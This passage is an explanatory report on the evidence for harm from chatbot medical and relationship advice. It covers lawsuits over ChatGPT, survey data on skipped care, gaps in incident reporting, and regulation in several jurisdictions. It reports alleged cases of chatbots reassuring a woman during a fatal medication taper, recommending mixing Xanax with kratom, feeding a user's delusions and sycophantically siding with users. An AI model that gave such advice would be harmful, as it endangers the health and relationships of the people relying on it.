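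The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death*. She expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times and described confusion and lost time, symptoms that resembled her earlier seizures. The complaint says that in her last exchange, on 11 February, she asked about a headache and ChatGPT told her it wasn't dangerous and was part of her brain's recovery. She died on or about the next day.

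The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, meaning that someone with epilepsy died suddenly and no other cause was found. According to the complaint, the lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest level doctors normally aim for. Her neurologist told the Times he would not have considered tapering the drug, given her history.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said Wan had used an older model that is no longer available, that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* appeared.

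If the messages are as reported, they are far better evidence of what the advice was than anything the bromide patient's doctors had. They can't show whether Wan would have stopped the drug anyway, or whether stopping it killed her. People with epilepsy can die suddenly even if they take their medicine, although uncontrolled seizures make it more likely. According to the complaint, she was sending more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025, so her case is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks a single question about a dose.

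OpenAI gave a similar answer in another case. Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued the company a year later. They allege that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI said he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, Futurism reports. Families need months to find the messages, hire lawyers and file a claim, so lawsuits, like published trials, will nearly always concern a model the company has since replaced.

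### Delayed and skipped care

Doctors have published at least one case of delayed care. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT's mistaken explanation of his symptoms and got treatment late. He was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can come before a stroke. Such cases are probably harder to notice than bromide poisoning, because people also put off seeing a doctor for many other reasons.

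Surveys cover many more people but collect much less about each of them. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent users said AI advice was the reason they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they "otherwise would have seen". This figure leaves out people who never meant to go, but it includes those who were right to stay at home.

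In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese estimate that the 14% represents 14 million American adults. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, because West Health says about 66 million adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. An estimate of 14 million would require 100 million recent users. The question about skipped visits went to 2,407 people, about 44% of the roughly 5,500 surveyed, so it may have covered a wider group than the quarter who said they had used AI for health. Either way, millions of people say they skipped a visit within a single month.

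KFF's poll found that 58% of people who used AI for mental health advice did not follow up with a clinician, according to Medical Economics (2026). The share was lower for physical health. Neither figure measures harm, because many of those who didn't follow up may not have needed to. For example, someone who asks how much protein is in an egg has no reason to see a doctor.

*Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 31% of ChatGPT users said they had changed medications based on its guidance, even though 68% were sceptical of what it told them. These figures don't show how many checked with a pharmacist first or how many became ill, but they suggest that doubting a chatbot doesn't always stop people from acting on its advice.

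### Reports of help need the same checks

In the West Health survey, 22% of users said AI had helped them identify a health issue earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Among recent users, 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. These figures do not show that AI helps twice as many people as it endangers.

Someone who says AI found a problem earlier may be right, but a doctor might have found it the following week, or the problem might have gone away. Patients are even less able to judge whether a test was unnecessary, since it might have found something. The 11% figure, by contrast, may be too low, because it includes only advice that people recognised as unsafe. The bromide patient would probably not have reported unsafe advice during the three months he was following it.

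Stories of rescue have the same gaps as stories of harm. Santoso's mother had a blood-pressure reading that supported ChatGPT's warning, which is better evidence than a user's impression. But nobody knows whether the family would have taken her to hospital that day without the warning. OpenAI has a reason to publish rescues and lawyers have a reason to publicise deaths, so comparing the number of each would mostly measure how heavily they were publicised.

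### Why doctors and regulators rarely see the advice

When a drug makes someone ill, a doctor can report it to a regulator, which can look for the same reaction in other patients. Chatbots have no equivalent reporting system. Alberta Doctors' Digest notes that ChatGPT Health, unlike a regulated medical device, has no such monitoring after its release.

*The invisible risks of AI-generated health information* (2026), a Nature Health paper by Kaicheng Yang of Binghamton University and his colleagues, argues that harm from AI health advice is hidden from the people who could correct it. The conversation stays on the company's platform, the user has nowhere to report bad advice, and independent researchers can't measure what happens afterwards. OpenAI has had doctors grade ChatGPT's health replies, and Anthropic searches Claude conversations for signs of harm, so Yang slightly overstates the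 problem when he says that nobody checks the advice at all. But both companies choose what to look for and what to publish.

Doctors may also never learn that a chatbot was involved. A patient with a worsening infection may say only that she "waited a few days", and the doctor has little reason to ask why. A standard question about AI use would be easy to add to hospital admission forms, but people who feared being judged might not answer it truthfully.

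Near misses are even less likely to be reported. One of the four researchers had gallstones, and a hospital told him to watch his diet. When he searched Google for a suitable diet, he got an AI summary of one that was supposed to get rid of gallstones, with a link to a Mayo Clinic article. The summary left out the article's warning that the remedy was ineffective and risky. He noticed the omission and later wrote about it, but most people who noticed would just close the page.

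Volunteers and international bodies have set up public databases of AI incidents, but these are incomplete. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that no government requires anyone to report chatbot incidents, and that most people don't know the databases exist. Some entries also involve no injured person. For example, *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes chatbots' bad medical advice as having directly led to harm, but it is based on two journals' reports of research studies.

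### What Yang and his colleagues propose

Yang and his colleagues want companies to give users their chat histories. This would have been useful in the bromide case, but only if the conversation still existed and the patient was well enough to find it. They also propose a system for flagging harmful advice so that someone can investigate it. Flagging would help with advice people recognise as harmful, and doctors could report the rest if they asked their patients about AI.

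For social media, they propose that companies label health content made with AI and hold it back until qualified medical bodies approve it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. This seems impractical on a large scale. DeVerna and colleagues, the same four researchers, say that health agencies can't feasibly check the millions of personalised messages AI could produce.

Their strongest proposal is to make AI companies liable for bad medical advice, as doctors are for malpractice. Yang doubts that companies will build a reporting system voluntarily, because it would conflict with their interest in making money. But patients would find it hard to win claims, because they would usually have to prove what the advice was and that it caused the injury. The bromide patient could hardly have proved this without a record of the conversation. Liability might even lead companies to delete conversations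 sooner, so it would work better if companies also had to keep them.

### What ten known cases can mean

We can learn very little about the total harm from the number of known cases unless we know what share of harms people report. This would be true, for example, if users had a billion health conversations with chatbots and ten cases of serious harm became public.

| Share of harms that become public | Actual number of harms | Harms per conversation |
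|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The same ten cases could mean that chatbots are very safe or that they injure many thousands of people. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Even for medicines, which have had reporting systems for decades, most harm goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that typically about 94% of side effects were never reported.

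A rise in known cases is just as hard to interpret. If publicity about the Wan lawsuit led people to report one harm in 100 instead of one in 1,000, known cases would rise tenfold even if chatbots had become no more dangerous. Some reported cases may also have had another cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient whose psychosis emerged during chatbot use, and they say it is still unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse.

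Case reports can still show how harm happens. After reading about the bromide patient, anyone can test whether a current chatbot suggests bromide to someone who wants to give up salt. But to estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose people without knowing whether AI had harmed them. They could ask everyone admitted with a stroke at a group of hospitals whether they had consulted a chatbot first, then compare how long users and non-users had waited before seeking care. The two groups might differ in age or other ways, but the study would include people whom the chatbot had told to hurry to hospital.

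### Separations blamed on chatbots

Harm to a relationship is harder to attribute to AI than medical harm is, because no test can show why a marriage ended. A separation may not even be a harm if one partner was miserable or afraid.

People are also more likely to ask a chatbot about a marriage that is already in trouble. Suppose 1,000 unhappy couples use a chatbot and 300 of them separate within a year. If 300 of 1,000 equally unhappy couples separate without using one, the chatbot has made no difference to the total, even though some of the first 300 will blame it. The total would also be the same if the chatbot had ended 50 marriages and saved 50 others. The couples it separated could tell a reporter what happened, while the couples it kept together might never know that it had helped.

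A report like the one about the husband who blamed ChatGPT for the end of his marriage can show what the chatbot wrote, if the reporter sees the messages, and whether the user repeated it to their partner. If the messages show that a wife first wrote about leaving in March and the chatbot first agreed with her in May, the chatbot didn't give her the idea, though it may have made her more certain. The messages can't show whether she would have stayed without the chatbot, and the reporter would still need to hear from both spouses.

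Harm is easier to trace when a user turns the chatbot's output against someone else. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports that described her as abusive and dangerous. He sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She asks the court in her *Complaint* (2026) to make OpenAI act on reports of abuse and warn people whom its records identify as targets. If her account is right, the recipients can confirm what he sent, while most partners could prove less about advice given in a private conversation.

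## What laws and product rules restrict, and what follows from them

Families who sue over a chatbot's advice mostly have to rely on general laws, such as those on negligence and defective products. Few laws deal with AI advice directly, and as of December 2026, most of those restrict what a company may call its chatbot or market it for. The same advice is often lawful if the company describes the product differently.

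### Laws against AI therapists

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. The act's list of licensed professionals includes marriage and family therapists, so a company that sold an AI marriage therapist would probably be breaking the law.

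The act prohibits a therapist from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with her clients, even if she reads and approves every message. She may use AI to keep notes, and apparently to draft a treatment plan for her review. A therapist who offered clients something like Therabot, with staff monitoring the conversations, would seem to break the law.

The Illinois General Assembly exempted religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A general-purpose chatbot may fit the self-help exemption, but a court would have to decide whether a conversation counts as self-help material. If it does, a woman in Illinois can talk to ChatGPT about her marriage on her own, but her therapist may not give her a chatbot and supervise it.

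Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has a higher maximum fine, $15,000 per violation, but a narrower ban. Companies may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care, including marriage and family therapy, if a person provided it. OpenAI didn't program ChatGPT specifically for therapy, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. Companies also may not state or imply that their AI can provide such care. For users, the bill requires the state to publish advice on using AI for mental health and on when to see a professional.

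The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny people a safe and effective treatment. The Therabot trial provides some support for this claim, but not for unsupervised products.

The FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription AI therapist for people with major depression who didn't want ordinary therapy. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the advisers hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, such as children and people at risk of suicide. They were also uneasy about a version sold without a prescription.

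### Laws against posing as a professional

California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars AI products from using any term or phrase that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can ask a court to stop it.

A chatbot that introduces itself as a registered nurse and tells someone to skip a tablet would violate this law, but the same advice would not if the company removed the word "nurse". The law addresses a real deception, but the Stanford experiments suggest that honest labels do little to protect people from bad advice.

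The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) includes a plan for a new enforcement code, which should eventually show how many cases the board handles.

A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would let users sue a company whose chatbot gave a substantive answer that only a licensed professional may give, in medicine and several other fields. Telling users that they were talking to AI would not protect the company. The bill would come close to requiring a professional for individual medical advice, but it would not affect ordinary relationship advice.

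### When medical software counts as a device

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
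- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

A chatbot for patients fails the third condition because its users aren't health care professionals. The guidance states that software that provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

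The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates for doctors a patient's risk of future heart problems from routine information, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. It reasons that people with little time are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

### How one conversation crosses the line

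Suppose the woman on blood-pressure tablets asks a chatbot what the tablets do, and then whether they can cause dizziness. Both are requests for general information that a textbook could provide. If she then writes that she has been dizzy since Monday and asks whether to skip tomorrow's dose, a "yes" or "no" is a recommendation about her own treatment.

The software is the same, and she has only added a fact about herself. To provide only general information, the chatbot would have to detect when she does this and hold back. It might reply that dizziness is a common side effect and that some people need a lower dose, but she could easily take that as a yes.

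Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on its maker's intended use, so one such reply doesn't automatically make the whole chatbot a device. Regulators can infer that intended use from advertising and design as well as from the terms of service. OpenAI can argue that it built ChatGPT to answer questions on any subject. That argument is weaker for ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health service that connects to medical records, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that the FDA should regulate it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* acknowledges that developers can find it hard to tell which products count as devices.

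The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some software that counts as a device. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), this software includes apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. This was reasonable for a fixed questionnaire, but it means the FDA has been lenient about triage, where tests have found some of chatbots' most dangerous errors.

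Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, took a similarly relaxed view in January 2026, saying that companies could offer software "simply providing information" without FDA regulation (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA*). But he also said, "We don't want people changing their medicines based on a screening tool" (quoted in Reason, *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, 2026). Some ChatGPT users say they have changed medicines on its guidance, so they evidently treat its replies as more than information.

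By August the FDA was asking whether its approach suited conversational AI. In a discussion paper, it considers how a conversation can move from informing a patient to directing what they do, and asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a reply any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Adding that phrase probably wouldn't make the reply less directive in the woman's case if the sentence before it had told her to skip the dose. It also matters whether a professional or a patient receives the answer, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

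One idea in the paper is to assess AI somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it afterwards. This makes sense only if monitoring can detect harm, and doctors and regulators now rarely see the advice a patient received. The paper sets no requirements, as the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses. The FDA took comments on the paper until 19 October (FDA, 2026).

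Companies can already get narrower products cleared. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced clearance in June 2026 for what the company calls the first medical device software to use a patient-facing language model. Clinicians choose the tasks for which to deploy its AI agents and connect the agents to patients' records. Regulators can also make exceptions, as they did for Utah's prescription pilot.

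Whether software counts as a medical device under European law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, including what it claims in advertising. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside body's assessment before it goes on sale, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could kill someone. The EU's AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds duties, including some on data quality and human oversight, but those duties don't apply yet. Neither law makes a general-purpose chatbot a medical device just because people ask it about symptoms.

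### Company terms and company advertising

OpenAI's *Usage Policies* of October 2025 prohibited using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean ChatGPT would stop discussing their health. OpenAI's Karan Singhal replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The rule seems aimed at people who pass ChatGPT's advice on to others rather than at people asking about their own medication.

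Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2025), if a business uses Claude to give consumers advice in a high-risk field such as healthcare, "a qualified professional in that field must review" the advice first. People who ask Claude directly get no such review.

OpenAI's terms exclude using ChatGPT for diagnosis, but its advertising encourages that use. The company promotes ChatGPT with the story of Ayrin Santoso's mother, and a user could fairly conclude from it that ChatGPT is meant to identify the cause of an illness.

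Warnings in AI replies have also become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive language models 500 medical questions in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*. About 26% of replies from 2022 models included a medical disclaimer, compared with about 1% from 2025 models. The old disclaimers may not have protected many people, but companies can hardly rely on their terms of service to warn someone who has read only the reply.

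### Why relationship advice is almost unregulated

The table shows how four of these rules would probably apply to two replies from a general-purpose chatbot.

| Rule | "Skip tomorrow's blood-pressure tablet" | "Leave your husband" |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Not covered | Lawful unless the company offers it as therapy |
| Nevada therapy law | Not covered | Lawful unless the system is specifically programmed for therapy |
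| California AB 489 | Unlawful only if the chatbot poses as a licensed professional | Unlawful only if the chatbot poses as a licensed professional |
| FDA device rules | May count towards making the software a device | Not covered |

Friends and relatives don't need a licence to advise someone to leave her husband, so licensing laws give no obvious grounds for stopping a chatbot from giving the same advice. A regulator would also need a standard for judging when advice is wrong, and no such standard exists for whether a marriage should end.

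Free speech is another obstacle, at least in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on free-speech grounds to SB 243, California's bill on companion chatbots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Senate passes bill that aims to make AI chatbots safer* (2025). The bill required companies to remind users every three hours that they weren't talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The governor signed a version that limited the timed reminders to minors. Even this law doesn't restrict what advice a chatbot may give about a partner. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to decide that question at an early stage of a suit against the companion company Character.AI, and let the suit continue.

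China's 2026 rules on AI companions come closest to a legal limit on sycophancy. They bar chatbots that "excessively cater to users", cause emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships, according to TechRadar's *Australian government proposes a ban on AI chatbots* (2026). A chatbot that convinced people they owed nobody an apology might fall under such a rule. But a regulator would have to decide which relationships deserve protection, because a chatbot that helped a woman leave a controlling husband would also have damaged a real relationship.

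### Lawsuits and wider duties

In December 2025, 42 American attorneys general asked AI companies to curb "sycophantic and delusional" replies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas and seven other states sued OpenAI. Arkansas sued the company for "misleading Arkansans" about ChatGPT's safety, according to its Attorney General's *News Releases* (2026).

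The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages emotional dependence and reinforces delusions, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The suits rely on consumer-protection law, so the states can win by proving that OpenAI misled people about safety, without proving that any particular reply was malpractice.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. The same report says all the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. Infobae mentions the Arkansas suit in an article about relationship advice, but the reported claims don't include bad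 advice about a partner.

Several governments have focused on children. The GUARD Act, a US bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors, passed a Senate committee 22–0 in April 2026, according to HNGN's *Senate Panel Unanimously Advances Bill to Ban AI Companion Chatbots for Children* (2026).

Australia's House of Representatives approved a bill in October 2026 that included a ban on chatbots seeking emotional intimacy, which Infobae says applies to minors. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and could face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026).

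Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, explains that the new duty covers AI chatbots and that companies will have to assess their risks at least once a year. Users will be able to sue for breaches. The harms Goel lists, including child sexual exploitation and threats of violence, are far more serious than poor advice about a quarrel. Neither article mentions the emotional-intimacy ban, so it is unclear how much of it remained after the Senate's changes.

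### Whether companies comply and where users go

An earlier Australian rule gives some idea of how companies respond. From 9 March 2026, chatbots had to keep under-18s away from content including pornography and self-harm material. A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed 50 popular AI products, according to iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. Nine had introduced or announced age checks, 11 filtered the content for everyone or planned to block Australians, and 30 had taken no visible steps.

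Some of the 30 may have complied later. But most of the large chat assistants had already begun complying, so a teenager who met an age check on ChatGPT could have looked for a smaller service without one. Australia's internet regulator found in a separate report that four companion services relied mainly on users to state their own age, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. The regulator has suggested making app stores and search engines block services that don't comply, which would make switching harder.

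The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in Illinois, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for clearer rules. One app, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and started describing it as a tool for self-care. The new wording may stop some people from mistaking the chatbot for a therapist, but it doesn't change its conversations with people who already rely on it.

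Better evidence on evasion comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after a privacy order. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Programmers are better than most people at evading a block, so the study can't show what someone seeking medical advice would do, but it suggests that a national ban on one popular chatbot would affect determined users only briefly.

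People blocked by a restriction may turn to something worse. After the FDA stopped 23andMe's health reports in 2013, customers could still take their raw genetic data to websites that interpreted it, though the data could badly mislead them. Tandy-Connor and colleagues (2018), in *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests*, rechecked raw results from 49 patients and found that 40% of the reported variants were not there. Those patients had been sent for checking, so the rate for all customers was probably lower.

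A chatbot's refusal could have a similar effect. If ChatGPT won't tell a man whether to leave his girlfriend, he might ask a friend, wait a few days, or open another app that will answer. OpenAI would need to know which he did to tell whether its rule had helped him.

### What happened when companies changed a chatbot abruptly

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two sudden changes to chatbots that people had grown attached to. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data-protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adults in other countries. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which users found colder and less sycophantic than the previous model.

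The researchers classified 54,861 posts in Reddit forums about the two products from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone". About 20% of these loss posts for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

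This is good evidence that an abrupt change can upset some users. It can't show how many, because people who post on these forums are often unusually heavy users, and one person can post many times. The team also measured language rather than illness. In August 2025, OpenAI initially removed older models from ChatGPT's menu as well as changing the tone, so some of the anger may have been about losing that choice.

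Neither change was a ban on advice. Someone who asks about one lab report has much less to lose from such a change than someone who talks to Replika every evening. The result is more relevant to people who regularly discuss their marriage with a chatbot, so reducing sycophancy may hurt some of them at first. De Freitas recommends that companies avoid updates that alter a model's warmth. Avoiding these updates would spare users distress, but that is a poor reason to keep a model that repeatedly tells them their partner is to blame. A company could announce the change early and let people keep the old version for a few weeks, unless the old version is dangerous.

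### What a study of a ban would have to measure

None of these studies measured whether restricting AI advice improved anyone's health or relationships. The experiment that paid volunteers to give up AI assistants comes closest, but it blocked every use of AI, not just advice.

Researchers could study the effects of the Illinois act by comparing people there with similar people in neighbouring states, before and after August 2025. They could ask how long people waited for treatment and how their symptoms changed, and ask both partners about the relationship. They would also need to record what people used instead of the banned products. Otherwise, if the two groups did equally well, researchers could not tell whether the ban had made no difference to people's welfare or people in Illinois had gone on asking ChatGPT.
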